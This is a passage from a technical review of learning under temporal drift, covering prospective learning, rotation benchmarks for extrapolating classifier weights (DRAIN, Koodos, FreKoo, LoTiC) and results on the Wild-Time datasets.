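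The chain can't be predicted far ahead because its probabilities converge to the same proportions whatever the starting state. De Silva and colleagues instead explain the long-run result by saying that the chain has an *invariant distribution*, a set of proportions that stays the same from step to step, and that such processes can't be predicted far ahead. That is a little too broad, because a chain that switches every time also has an invariant distribution, half 0s and half 1s, yet anyone who has seen one value can predict every later one.

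To give credit for short-range forecasts, the learner can discount the future, so that each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The best discounted error is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{h=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{h-1}\,\tfrac12(1-0.8^h) = \frac12 - \frac{0.4\,(1-\gamma)}{1-0.8\,\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is $0.5 - 0.04/0.28 \approx 0.357$. In the simulation, a learner that estimated the switching probability from the data reached this value, while the pooled model stayed at chance. The value depends heavily on the discount, falling to 0.17 for $\gamma = 0.5$ and rising to 0.48 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

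Scheduled resets can also make a forgetting chain partly predictable. If something resets the chain to 0 every ten steps, the forecaster knows its state at each reset and is uncertain only in between. The lowest possible error, averaged over the ten steps, is about 0.28, no matter how far ahead the forecast is.

### Training with time as an input

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the predictor with the lowest average error on past data. In *prospective ERM*, De Silva and colleagues keep this procedure but give the predictor the time $s$ as an additional input. A single function $g(s,x)$ can then represent a different rule for each time step, and the learner predicts the future by entering a future value of $s$.

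Their main theorem says that, with enough data, prospective ERM comes as close as desired to the prospective Bayes risk, with probability as close to 1 as desired, under two conditions. First, the set of candidate predictors, which may grow as data accumulate, must contain ones whose risk approaches the Bayes risk. In other words, the candidates have to include the pattern. Second, each candidate's past error must come close to its long-run future error, for all candidates in the set at once. (Strictly, the theorem uses the highest of several running averages of past error, whereas the experiments use the plain average.)

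The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose one candidate alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and another alternates until step 1,000 and then always predicts 0. At step 1,000 both have the same record, so past data can't show which one to use. If the set contains such a candidate for every possible stopping point, there is always one whose good record is about to end. Adding candidates slowly solves this, because the learner then tests each one well beyond its stopping point before it can choose that candidate. A second theorem shows that a suitable schedule exists whenever the candidates can be listed one by one and the list includes nearly optimal ones. Repeating patterns of every whole-number length can be listed this way, so the learner doesn't need to know the cycle's length in advance, provided that length has some upper limit.

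The theorem covers only finite families of processes, because a single deadline must work for every process in the family. Alternating coins with every possible bias already form an infinite family. The theorem also doesn't give the amount of data needed, which the paper calculates only for periodic processes. The schedule for adding candidates depends on the unknown processes, while the networks in the experiments have a fixed size from the start. The paper doesn't test whether any natural data meet the conditions, and past data alone could not settle this, because the second condition concerns future errors. De Silva and colleagues leave open which real applications would benefit.

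Time can matter even when it affects the labels of only some inputs. In one of the paper's constructions, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 occur equally often, and only the label of 0 flips from step to step. If the labels are otherwise free of noise, a pooled model learns the two stable labels and is wrong on half of the zeros, or a sixth of all inputs. (The paper's proof gives a third, because it adds the error rates of the two alternating steps instead of averaging them.) The pooled model beats chance, but a model that also uses the time can reach zero error.

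### Digits and photographs on a timetable

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made four tasks from classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, and numbered the labels from 1 in each, so an image from class 4 has label 4 in the first task and label 1 in the second. The task changed every ten steps in a fixed cycle, with one image per step for 50,000 steps. Each learner trained on the images up to some step and then predicted the labels of the rest without further training.

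The experiments compared prospective ERM with three learners that did not receive the time. *Follow-the-Leader* is a pooled model. *Online SGD* is an incrementally updated model that adjusts its weights once per step, using the last eight examples. *Bayesian gradient descent* is a method for learning a succession of tasks without being told when they change. On both image collections, the risk of prospective ERM approached the Bayes risk, while the other three did far worse. Chance-level risk was 0.742. In a simpler synthetic version, two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 20 steps. The error of prospective ERM fell to zero, while the error of many of the online learners spiked at each switch.

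The comparison shows that a model needs the time as an input to follow a timetable, which is almost true by construction. It doesn't show that prospective ERM would beat a frequently retrained model on data with a weaker pattern, because the test froze every learner for thousands of steps and the data always followed the timetable.

In another experiment, the process switched every ten steps between two Markov chains, one moving between the first two tasks and the other between the last two. Prospective ERM again approached the Bayes risk. But when a single chain chose the task, without resets or a timetable, prospective ERM and Follow-the-Leader did equally well, even when the measure discounted the future at 0.95. Knowing the latest task would have helped with short-range forecasts here, but the time alone doesn't determine which task that was.

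De Silva and colleagues avoided the standard benchmarks for learning from a succession of tasks because, they argue, the data in those benchmarks do not change predictably. They also wanted longer horizons than the benchmarks offer, and tasks for which the best predictor changes over time. The choice is reasonable for a first demonstration, but it means that every positive result comes from data built to contain a pattern the method can use.

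### The encoding of time as an assumption

A network that receives the step number as a plain number cannot easily represent a cycle. The researchers therefore converted the time into 50 numbers, the sines and cosines of $\pi t/i$ for $i = 1$ to 25. These waves have periods of $2i$ steps, or 2, 4, and so on up to 50. The image tasks repeated every 40 steps, which matches one of these periods exactly. None of the waves would match a yearly cycle in daily data.

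The choice of waves and the place where the time entered the network both made a large difference. On MNIST, the slower set of waves commonly used in language models to encode word positions performed poorly because many of its values hardly changed over time. On CIFAR-10, attaching the time to the input image rather than feeding it in after the image-processing layers raised the risk by almost 0.2.

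*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) compared the waves with powers of time ($t, t^2, t^3$ and so on) on two processes. One alternated between two tasks, and in the other the inputs and the boundary between two classes rose at a constant rate. The waves worked best on the alternating process, where the powers did poorly, and the powers worked best on the rising one. Both networks have a rule for any future date, but the encoding largely determines whether the rule repeats the past or continues a slope. Someone who doesn't know which kind of change to expect would have to choose the encoding by testing each on the most recent data, held back from training, and that works only if the pattern lasts.

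In the follow-up, Bai, Shuai and colleagues also let the number of examples per step vary at random, with none at some steps, and the network still learned the alternating process. Roughly 250 examples were enough when the network could train on them repeatedly, but it needed nearly ten times as many when it could use each one only once. Decision trees with time as an input also worked and approached the Bayes risk faster than the network. The paper describes all these results as preliminary.

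### Predictions that change the data

De Silva and colleagues' fourth example is a chain whose probability of staying in the same state depends on the learner's prediction. Their learner estimates this probability for each possible prediction, then plans a sequence of predictions, accounting for how each one will affect later values.

In such a process, a learner can sometimes do better by influencing the sequence as well as forecasting it. Suppose that predicting 1 guarantees that the sequence keeps its current value, while predicting 0 makes the next value a fair coin flip. If the sequence is at 1, the learner can keep predicting 1 and always be right. If it is at 0, the learner can do no better than guess the next value. An opponent such as a malware author would instead try to make successful predictions fail.

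However, the published simulation doesn't test any of this. It sets the probability of staying put to 0.1 for both predictions, so the predictions don't affect the process. The process is therefore the same chain as before, with the same best discounted error of 0.357.

*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to decisions that influence later data, under conditions similar to the original ones. How fast the learner converges remains an open problem. In the paper's test, an agent moves along a track of seven cells, two of which provide rewards. Every ten steps a new reward appears at one of the two cells and then decays, and five steps later the same happens at the other. A good agent has to leave a cell that still gives a small reward to reach the other one in time.

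After 200 steps of random exploration, the new method needed about 20 more to reach the best possible performance. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods, which learn from rewards by trial and error, reached it only when given the time as an input, and then orders of magnitude more slowly. Part of the gap may come from planning. The new method checks every sequence of moves up to a fixed length, which requires knowing how the agent can move, while the other methods learn without this knowledge. Checking every sequence is feasible only because the track is small, with 729 sequences for six moves.

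The agent's decisions determine where it is and which rewards it sees, but the rewards appear on the same schedule whatever it does. As with the alternating coin, the agent therefore has to anticipate changes that depend only on time.

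## Rotating shapes and digits: a trend made to continue

Researchers who extrapolate drift usually test a new method first on data they rotate themselves, so that they know exactly how the future differs from the past. In *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, the data are points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, or "moons", and the classifier has to assign each point to its moon. Each period supplies 200 new points, half from each moon, with a little random scatter. All the points rotate by 18° from one period to the next, so twenty periods make a full circle. The classifier trains on the first 15 periods, at angles from 0° to 252°. It is then tested on the last five, at 270° to 342°, without having trained on any data from those periods. A second test does the same with images of handwritten digits, using 200 different images per period.

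Earlier tests were easier. Bai and colleagues rotated the moons by 18° per period over ten periods and the digits by 15° per period over five, and tested only on the last period, one step ahead. Yu and colleagues also use a version with 50 periods at irregular moments, in which the data rotate 18° per unit of time over about 50 units. The last 15 periods are for testing, so the horizon is long, but the 35 training periods cover about one and three-quarter turns and therefore already include every test orientation. In the 20-period test, the test orientations do not appear in training, although the last one, at 342°, is only 18° from the first training period.

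### Why the pooled model gets contradictory labels

As the pair of moons rotates, one moves into places the other occupied earlier. A point there has one label in some periods and the opposite label in others. The pooled model doesn't receive the date, so it has to give the point the same label in every period, which will be wrong in some of them.

How often this happens depends on the center of rotation. If the moons turned about the midpoint between them, a half turn would put each one where the other had been. Test periods 15 to 19 (counting from 0) would then have the same inputs as training periods 5 to 9, with all the labels reversed. The remaining training periods would have conflicting labels and cancel out, so a pooled model would get nearly every test point wrong.

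In fact its error is only 18.5%, so the moons probably turn about some other point. In the coordinates produced by the software library scikit-learn, for example, one moon is half of a circle centered on the origin. Turning it about the origin only slides it along that circle, which the other moon crosses in just one place. By a rough calculation, a rule that uses only a point's distance from the origin would misclassify about 9% of the points at any angle. So the contradictions may be less severe than the usual description of this test suggests.

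Digits produce fewer contradictions, because a 4 is still a 4 at any angle, although an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Rotated digits are difficult for the pooled model mainly because its training data has no images at the tested angles.

### Repeating a step or repeating a rule

The simplest rotating classifier has a straight boundary through the origin. Its two weights at period $t$ are $w_t = (\cos 18°t,\ \sin 18°t)$, and it assigns a point $x$ to the first class if $w_t \cdot x$ is positive. The weights move around a circle as the data rotate.

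A learner that knows the current weights and their exact rate of change can extend them along a straight line, the tangent to the circle. One period ahead, the boundary has turned by 17.4°, close to the correct 18°. Five periods ahead, it has turned by 57.5° instead of 90°. The turn stays below 90° however far the learner extends the line.

The alternative is to repeat the rule that produces each change:

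$$w_{t+1} = R\,w_t, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 18° & -\sin 18° \\ \sin 18° & \cos 18° \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights change differently each period, but $R$ stays the same. A learner that has estimated $R$ accurately can apply it any number of times. This is why most recent methods look for a fixed linear rule.

*Gradient interpolation*, which Nasery and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on the straight-line approximation. The network $f(x,t)$ takes the time as an input. During training, the method computes the prediction for a slightly earlier time, adds the rate of change multiplied by the gap, and compares the result with the label at time $t$:

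$$f(x,t) \approx f(x,t-\delta) + \delta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial t}(x,t-\delta).$$

A network that fits the data both directly and through this approximation should follow a trend over time that continues at least a little into the future. Bai and colleagues object that time affects only the network's activation functions (the nonlinear functions between its layers), while all other weights stay fixed.

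Their own method, DRAIN, lets every weight change. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, receives an encoded version of the previous period's weights, updates its memory and generates weights for the current period. The method then adds a multiple of the weights from the last few periods. Training adjusts the recurrent network so that the generated classifier does well on the current period's data. After the last training period, one more step produces a classifier for the future. DRAIN's error on the moons was 3.2%, compared with 7.1% without the added older weights. The recurrent network can learn a constant rule, but its design doesn't require it to.

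### Linear motion in a compressed space

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, do build in such a rule. Their method, Koodos, fits weights $\theta_i$ to each observed period and uses an encoder, a small network, to compress them into a short list of numbers $z_i$. In this compressed space the rate of change depends linearly on the current state, so the state at any later time has a simple formula:

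$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz, \qquad z(t) = e^{K(t-t_i)}z_i.$$

A second network, the decoder, turns $z(t)$ back into weights. All the parts train together. The training penalizes both classification errors and differences between the weights fitted to a period and those the rule predicts for it from earlier periods. Because the model treats time as continuous, the periods need not be evenly spaced.

The idea comes from Koopman theory, which shows that complicated motion can become linear if we describe it with enough suitable quantities, possibly infinitely many. A steady rotation needs only two, the cosine and sine of the angle.

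Cai and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and labels changes smoothly, "without abrupt jumps", and argue that the weights must then also change smoothly. Their derivation inverts the matrix that links changes in the weights to changes in the classifier. This requires each change in the classifier to correspond to exactly one change in the weights, but in large networks many different weight changes usually have the same effect. The weights can therefore change smoothly when the data drifts smoothly, but they don't have to.

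Even if the path is smooth, each period's weights contain estimation error. Yu and colleagues try to keep this error out of the forecast. Their first method, FreKoo, writes the history of the weights as a sum of waves, treating the strongest as trend and cycle and the rest as noise. As in Koodos, a linear rule advances the strong part. The method doesn't extrapolate the rest, but discourages jumps in it during training. The user has to choose in advance where to separate the two parts. Each wave also has to fit into the record a whole number of times. Here the record's fifteen periods cover only three quarters of a turn, so no wave matches the 20-period cycle.

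FreKoo++ learns the waves instead of taking them from a fixed list. It describes the compressed weights as

$$z(t) = \sum_k e^{\sigma_k t}\left(p_k\cos\omega_k t - q_k\sin\omega_k t\right),$$

where the vectors $p_k$ and $q_k$ set the size of each wave, $\omega_k$ is its speed, and $\sigma_k$ is its rate of growth or decay. A slow, persistent wave gets a weight near 1 and continues into the future. A fast or fading one stays mostly at its last value. In the terms of the threshold example, FreKoo++ takes a nearly full step for the part of the change that seems to persist and almost none for the rest.

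Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the forecast error. If no wave grows, the error caused by misestimating a wave's speed increases at most in proportion to the horizon. For example, a learner that estimates the rotation at 18.5° per period instead of 18° is off by 0.5° after one period and by 7.5° after fifteen. If a wave grows, the bound increases exponentially, so the training penalizes growth in the waves that will be extrapolated.

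These error rates, in percent, come from experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues. The first row gives the lowest error among the pooled, last-period and incrementally updated models.

| Method | Moons, one period ahead | Digits, one period ahead | Moons, irregular times | Digits, irregular times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple model | 14.9 (last-period) | 10.1 (incremental) | 13.5 (pooled) | 6.6 (pooled) |
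| Gradient interpolation | 3.5 | 7.7 | – | – |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 7.5 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Koodos | 1.3 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| FreKoo | 1.0 | 6.9 | – | – |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

One period ahead, every extrapolation method beats the simple models on both datasets, but many of the differences among the methods are within the spread between runs. The methods differ much more clearly on the longer test. DRAIN, which had an error of 3.2% on the moons one period ahead, does worse than guessing on the longer test. Uneven spacing explains only part of this, since a variant of DRAIN that accounts for the gaps still had an error of 46.2%. On the digits, where the pooled model has already seen all the test angles, even FreKoo++ beats it by less than three percentage points.

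### LoTiC: a small changing core

These methods need a lot of computation when the classifier is a large pretrained network, because the encoder and decoder have to process every weight that changes. *LoRA*, a type of adapter, is a common way to reduce the number of these weights. It freezes each large weight matrix and adds an update $BA$, the product of a tall narrow matrix $B$ and a short wide matrix $A$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an inner width of 8, the update has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824.

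A series of separately trained adapters is still a poor record of drift. If one doubles $B$ and halves $A$, their product is unchanged, so two adapters can look very different and do the same thing. LoTiC, the method of *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, therefore uses the same $B$ and $A$ in every period and puts a small square matrix between them:

$$\Delta W_t = B\,F_t\,A.$$

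Only the core $F_t$ changes over time. With an inner width of 8 it contains 64 numbers. In the rotation tests it follows the formula

$$F_t = \exp(tW), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_{t+1} = \exp(W)\,F_t,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix of the same size and $\exp$ is the matrix exponential. Each period multiplies the core by the same matrix, just as $R$ multiplied the weights of the straight boundary. In fact, a two-by-two core can reproduce that rotation exactly. With $\omega$ equal to 18° in radians,

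$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\omega \\ \omega & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad \exp(tW) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega t & -\sin\omega t \\ \sin\omega t & \cos\omega t \end{pmatrix}.$$

LoTiC fits $B$, $A$ and $W$ to all 15 training periods at once. To get a classifier for period 17, the user sets $t = 17$. The method never compares two noisy sets of weights, and it has no decoder. Because all periods help determine the same $W$, their sampling errors partly average out, as they did when the spam filter's operator fitted a line to many thresholds instead of two.

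The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the five future periods and three runs. The column headings give the pretrained network's number of parameters, and a dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | Moons, 66M | Moons, 8B | Digits, 86M | Digits, 0.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 18.5 | 21.8 | 20.0 | 16.6 |
| Last-period | 12.7 | 12.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 |
| DRAIN on adapters | 21.4 | – | 61.8 | – |
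| Koodos on adapters | 11.9 | – | 61.3 | – |
| FreKoo on adapters | 11.8 | – | 28.7 | – |
| LoTiC | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

On the moons, LoTiC nearly eliminates the error. With the 66M network, its error stayed near 1% for inner widths from 4 to 512, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of size. On the digits it makes about half as many errors as the strongest competitors, two other methods for pretrained networks that scored 18.7% with the smaller network and 15.5% with the larger one. The researchers chose the settings using data from the observed periods only, so the comparison meets the conditions for a fair time-ordered test. (LoTiC also led in nine of ten settings with portraits and text.)

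The last-period model does better than the pooled model on the moons but far worse on the digits. Recent data are much less useful for the digits because the test images are turned by up to 90° beyond the last training period's 252°. The last-period model trains only on images at 252°, while the pooled model trains on images at many angles, including some near that of the last test period.

It is unclear how much of LoTiC's remaining 8.6% error on the digits comes from imperfect extrapolation and how much from learning to read digits with only 200 images per period, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the future periods themselves. LoTiC's developers also modified DRAIN, Koodos and FreKoo to work on adapters, so we can learn little from their results about how the original methods would do with small networks. The figures aren't comparable with those from the older test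 either, where the last-period model's error on the moons one period ahead was higher than its average over five periods here.

### Right for one period, then stuck

Koodos on adapters was as accurate as LoTiC on the 15 training periods of the moons, and it was also accurate one period ahead. After that, its boundary stopped turning, while LoTiC's kept turning correctly through all five periods.

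The average errors fit this description. A boundary that stops at the first future angle is behind by 0°, 18°, 36°, 54° and 72° over the five periods, and the last-period model's boundary is behind by 18° more in each. The stuck boundary should therefore do only somewhat better, and its average error is 11.9%, compared with 12.7% for the last-period model.

A good fit to the past is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a rule that continues. The adapted Koodos has about 466 million trainable parameters, compared with 226,000 for LoTiC, but only 15 periods from which to learn how the adapter changes. Many rules can reproduce 15 positions. Some continue the rotation and others stop it, and the training data can't show which is right. The sequences that alternate until some step and then stop posed the same problem.

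One possible cause is the decoder, which is trained to produce weights only for the compressed states of observed periods. Even if the linear rule carries the state forward correctly, the decoder may produce poor weights from a state unlike any it has processed. This would also explain why the original Koodos did well at much longer horizons in the irregular test, where the rotation had already gone past a full turn and future states could resemble earlier ones. LoTiC avoids the problem because it obtains future updates from the same matrix product as past ones. However, no published experiment has isolated this explanation, and the two tests also differ in network size and in the number and spacing of periods.

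LoTiC's success also has two possible explanations, its small core and its formula, which repeats the same multiplication every period. The paper also describes a recurrent core and one that a small network computes from the date, but it reports the rotation results only for the exponential core. So we can't tell whether a small core would have continued the rotation without a built-in constant rule. The stall does show that a test one period ahead is too weak, because a method can pass it by nudging the last model slightly in the right direction without having learned the rotation.

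### What the test guarantees

The rotation tests meet nearly every condition for extrapolation. The angle alone determines the whole change, even though the classifier may have millions of weights. It increases by the same amount each period, or at a constant rate when the times are irregular. The two moons keep their shapes and remain equally common, and nothing changes abruptly.

The periods are also close together compared with the cycle. A learner could not tell a turn of 190° between periods from a turn of 170° the other way. With steps of 18°, the natural assumption that the data took the shorter turn is correct.

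Estimation error is small too. If 200 points determined the angle to within about 2°, the step would be nine times the error. In the threshold example, repeating a steady step beat keeping the last estimate once the step was more than twice the error.

Even when data change this regularly, a model's weights don't always do so. Hoover, James and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*, fit a linear rule to the weights of very small networks, with 17 or 27 weights each. Their artificial data rotate, oscillate or expand over four cycles of 100 steps. They fit the rule on three cycles and use it to predict the weights in the fourth, supplying the cycle length in advance. Average accuracy ranged from 0.981 to 1.000, as good as retraining on the new data at every step. When data repeat exactly, though, one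 could also reuse the model saved 100 steps earlier.

When they first trained the networks with three classes, accuracy fell to about 0.3, no better than chance. Once a network of this kind classifies its examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further just by making its outputs larger. More than 99% of the weights in the second layer therefore grew or shrank at a nearly constant rate. This trend came from the training procedure, not the data, and it broke the forecast because the rule for repeating weights no longer applied. A penalty on large weights reduced the share of weights with this trend to 3.4% and restored accuracy to 1.000.

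The FreKoo++ results similarly suggest that the fitted weights follow a more complicated path than the data do. When Yu and colleagues fixed all growth and decay rates at zero, leaving only waves of constant size, the error on the irregular moons rose from 1.3% to 9.7%, even though a rotation neither grows nor fades.

### If the rotation changes speed, stops or reverses

All the rotation tests above keep the speed constant through training and testing, so they don't show how these methods behave when the rotation unexpectedly speeds up, slows down, stops or reverses. The oscillating data of Hoover and colleagues do change direction, but on a schedule that the learner has already seen three times. A small calculation shows how much an unexpected change could matter.

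Suppose a straight line through the center of a round cloud of points separates two classes. A classifier whose line is off by $\delta$ degrees, up to 180°, misclassifies a fraction $\delta/180$ of the points. The true line has turned 18° per period so far, and the learner knows its latest position exactly. The table shows the average error over the next five periods for a learner that keeps the last line, one that turns it at half the past speed, and one that turns it at the full past speed.

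| What the true line does next | Keep the last line | Continue at 9° | Continue at 18° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to 27° per period | 45% | 30% | 15% |
| Continues at 18° | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Slows to 9° | 15% | 0% | 15% |
| Stops | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Continues for two periods, then reverses at 18° | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Reverses at 18° immediately | 30% | 45% | 60% |

If the rotation stops or reverses immediately, full extrapolation loses exactly as much as it would have gained if the rotation had continued. The break-even probability is therefore one half, as it was for absolute error in the threshold example. In the late reversal, full extrapolation is perfect for two periods but is still the worst of the three forecasts over all five periods.

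Using the whole history helps when the speed is constant but can hurt when it has changed. Suppose the line turns by 18° per period up to period 9, then by 9° per period through the end of training at period 14 and all five test periods. A learner that fits one constant speed to all 15 angles by least squares estimates 15.3° per period. Its average error on the test periods is about 20%, compared with 15% for keeping the last line. A learner that repeats the latest change makes no errors, because in this example it measures the angles perfectly. With noisy angles, it would face the earlier trade-off over how much history to keep. LoTiC's core is more flexible than a single speed, so its error might be smaller than this calculation suggests. But its formula also applies one unchanging matrix $W$ to the entire history and cannot give recent periods more weight.

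## School portraits, news and scientific papers: natural change over years

Researchers programmed the digits to keep rotating, but only tests on dated records can show whether natural changes, such as those in hairstyles and news topics, continue in a way that a model can use. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected the datasets that several later studies rely on.

### What Wild-Time measured

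Four of the five datasets matter here, and the fifth contains hospital records.

| Dataset | Input | Label | Years | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | Photo from an American high-school yearbook | Male or female | 1930–2013 | 37,000 |
| Headlines | Headline from the Huffington Post | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2018 | 64,000 |
| Paper titles | Title from the preprint server arXiv | One of 172 subjects | 2007–2022 | 2.1 million |
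| Satellite images | Image of a site | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2017 | 119,000 |

Yao and colleagues chose data that change gradually because they expected models to extrapolate gradual change better than sudden change. They also chose only datasets on which models lost substantial accuracy after the training years, so we can't use their collection to estimate how common harmful drift is.

They test models in two ways. In the fixed test, they train a model on all data from before one cut-off date and test it on all later years. In the stream test, they update the model in every period and test each version on the next few periods, covering ten years for portraits, six for paper titles and satellite images, and three for headlines.

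In the fixed test, the pooled model's accuracy fell from 98.0% on portraits from the training years to 79.5% on later ones. It fell from 79.4% to 70.4% on headlines and from 53.8% to 45.9% on paper titles. Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the six fixed-test results in their main table average about 11.5 points, or 15% of the starting score. Even this is higher than a typical cut-off date would give, because they tried a range of dates and kept the one with the largest drop for each dataset.

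They compared the pooled model with twelve other ways of training. Some look for features that stay useful in every period, and others update the model incrementally while limiting what it forgets. None was consistently better than the pooled model. But none of the twelve extrapolates from past trends, even though one reason for collecting dated data was that models might learn from them.

### Repeating the last change in a network's weights

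Madaan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) did test extrapolation on these data. Their learner fine-tunes a network on each period in turn and saves the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. It must then build a model for future periods from the saved weights alone.

The simplest choice is to keep $\theta_T$, the incrementally updated model. The learner can also average all the saved weights, or shrink the latest ones by multiplying them by a number slightly below 1. To extrapolate, it applies the formula from the threshold example to every weight in the network. It chooses the step factor $a$ from 30 values between −1 and 1 by testing the forecast on the latest known step.

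Madaan and colleagues left out methods such as DRAIN and Koodos. They think these methods need too much computation for large networks, and that ten yearly snapshots are too few to learn a curved path through millions of dimensions.

The table gives their error rates in the stream test, in percent, converted from accuracies. EWC is a version of incremental updating that penalizes changes to weights that mattered in earlier periods.

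| Model | Portraits | Headlines | Paper titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 7.9 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 67.2 |
| Incrementally updated | 7.4 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| EWC | 7.2 | 29.9 | 56.8 | 82.0 |
| Average of saved weights | 12.7 | 31.2 | 58.9 | 71.4 |
| Shrunken latest weights | 7.4 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 67.7 |
| Extrapolated weights | 18.2 | 33.7 | 59.3 | 87.5 |

No method in the table clearly beats the incrementally updated model on any dataset. EWC on portraits and the pooled model on satellite images are ahead by half a point or less, which is about the spread between runs. Extrapolation has the highest error in every column.

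The method could have roughly matched the incrementally updated model, because the formula returns that model when $a = 0$ and the range of values included numbers close to 0. The extra 11 points of error on portraits therefore came from choosing the wrong step factor. A factor that suited the last known year evidently didn't suit the next ten. Madaan and colleagues remark that a value of 1.0 was always best in the rehearsal on the Wild-Time data. The position of the remark suggests that they mean the step factor, in which case the learner took the full step every time. They may instead mean the shrinking factor, for which 1.0 leaves the weights unchanged.

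For the news data, the learner updated two language models, T5-small (70 million weights) and T5-large (770 million), every month between 2012 and 2016. Extrapolation again did worse than the incrementally updated model, both at predicting text and at summarizing articles. In a yearly version of the summarization test, the extrapolated weights had a perplexity of 9.27 over the next two years, compared with 7.58 for the latest weights.

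For monthly summarization, Madaan and colleagues also chose the step factor using future data, to see how extrapolation would perform with ideal tuning. The best factor still fluctuated from month to month, and was often below 1 and sometimes negative. A value below 1 is compatible with useful extrapolation, since the best factor in the threshold example was only 0.37 despite a strong trend. The fluctuation is a more serious problem, because last month's best factor doesn't indicate whether to step forward or back this month.

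The test puts extrapolation at a disadvantage because the step does not grow with the horizon, so the same extrapolated weights are used for next month and for the month a year from now. If the weights moved by the same amount every month, the twelfth month would need a step factor of 12, far outside the range. Madaan and colleagues partly address this with two variants. One learns a single typical change from the whole series of weights, and the other also lets the step grow with the horizon. With these variants, perplexity changed by less than 1% and remained worse than with the latest weights.

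Shrinking the weights was the only method that never made the news results worse. The best factor was about 0.957 for the small network and 0.988 for the large one, but the gain was tiny, with a perplexity of 7.59 instead of 7.66 in the second future year. Madaan and colleagues attribute the gain to the weights having grown during months of sequential training. Larger weights make a network more confident, and a network does better on an unfamiliar month with a little less confidence. Shrinking lowers that confidence without forecasting how the data will change. Extrapolation probably enlarges the weights further, because the last change in the weights includes some of this growth and the formula adds it again. Hoover and colleagues had a similar problem with weights that grew because of the training procedure rather than the data.

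### Why saved weights need not form a path

In a tiny network that computes $f(x) = g(w_1x) + g(w_2x)$, where $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function, swapping $w_1$ and $w_2$ doesn't change the predictions. If the best weights are 1 and 3 in January and 1.1 and 3.1 in February, a learner that trains a new network each month may find $(1, 3)$ in January and $(3.1, 1.1)$ in February. Both networks are perfect for their month, but the difference between them is $(2.1, -1.9)$. Adding that difference to February's weights gives $(5.2, -0.8)$, when the right weights for March are 1.2 and 3.2. Averaging the two networks also fails, since it gives $(2.05, 2.05)$, a network with two identical halves.

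A layer with 100 such units can represent the same function with its units in 100! different orders. Training can also produce networks that differ in more than the order of their units but predict about equally well. The difference between two separately trained networks therefore comes mostly from chance in training.

Madaan and colleagues show this on artificial data whose true coefficients follow a cubic curve over time. A linear regression has only one best set of coefficients, so its estimates follow the curve, and extrapolating them predicts the next coefficients well. A neural network can fit each period just as closely, but its extrapolated weights do much worse. The drift was the same smooth curve in both cases, so the network's worse results came from how it represented that drift.

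Starting each period's training from the previous period's weights mostly prevents such exchanges, and it improved every method in the language-modeling test. When Madaan and colleagues plot the saved weights along the two directions in which they vary most, the weights form a smooth curve if trained sequentially and a scatter if trained separately.

However, a smooth curve in such a plot is weak evidence of a trend. A random walk in many dimensions also looks smooth there, even though its past steps don't help predict the next one. With sequential training, the last change in the model reflects the new data, but whether the next change will resemble it depends on the data.

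### A small core fitted to the whole record

LoTiC trains one adapter on all past periods together, and only a small core of the adapter changes with the date, by a constant rule. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* tests it on portraits, headlines and paper titles, with a single cut-off between training and test data for each. For portraits, training covers 1930–1969 in 20 two-year periods, and testing covers 22 more, up to 2013. Training covers four years for headlines and ten for paper titles, and testing covers three and six.

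The table gives error rates in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. DINOv2 is a family of pretrained image networks, and the other models are pretrained language models.

| Data and network | Pooled | Incrementally updated | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, DINOv2-B (86M) | 13.8 ± 0.9 | 11.7 ± 0.3 | 9.3 ± 0.4 |
| Portraits, DINOv2-L (0.3B) | 12.5 ± 0.9 | 10.9 ± 1.0 | 6.1 ± 0.6 |
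| Headlines, DistilBERT (66M) | 29.2 ± 0.2 | 29.1 ± 0.4 | 28.4 ± 0.2 |
| Headlines, Qwen3 (0.6B) | 30.7 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 27.9 ± 0.5 |
| Headlines, LLaMA-3 (8B) | 19.3 ± 0.4 | 19.5 ± 0.4 | 19.0 ± 0.2 |
| Paper titles, DistilBERT (66M) | 54.1 ± 0.1 | 56.9 ± 0.1 | 51.8 ± 0.0 |
| Paper titles, Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53.2 ± 0.4 | 54.5 ± 0.1 | 48.4 ± 0.3 |
| Paper titles, LLaMA-3 (8B) | 43.5 ± 0.3 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |

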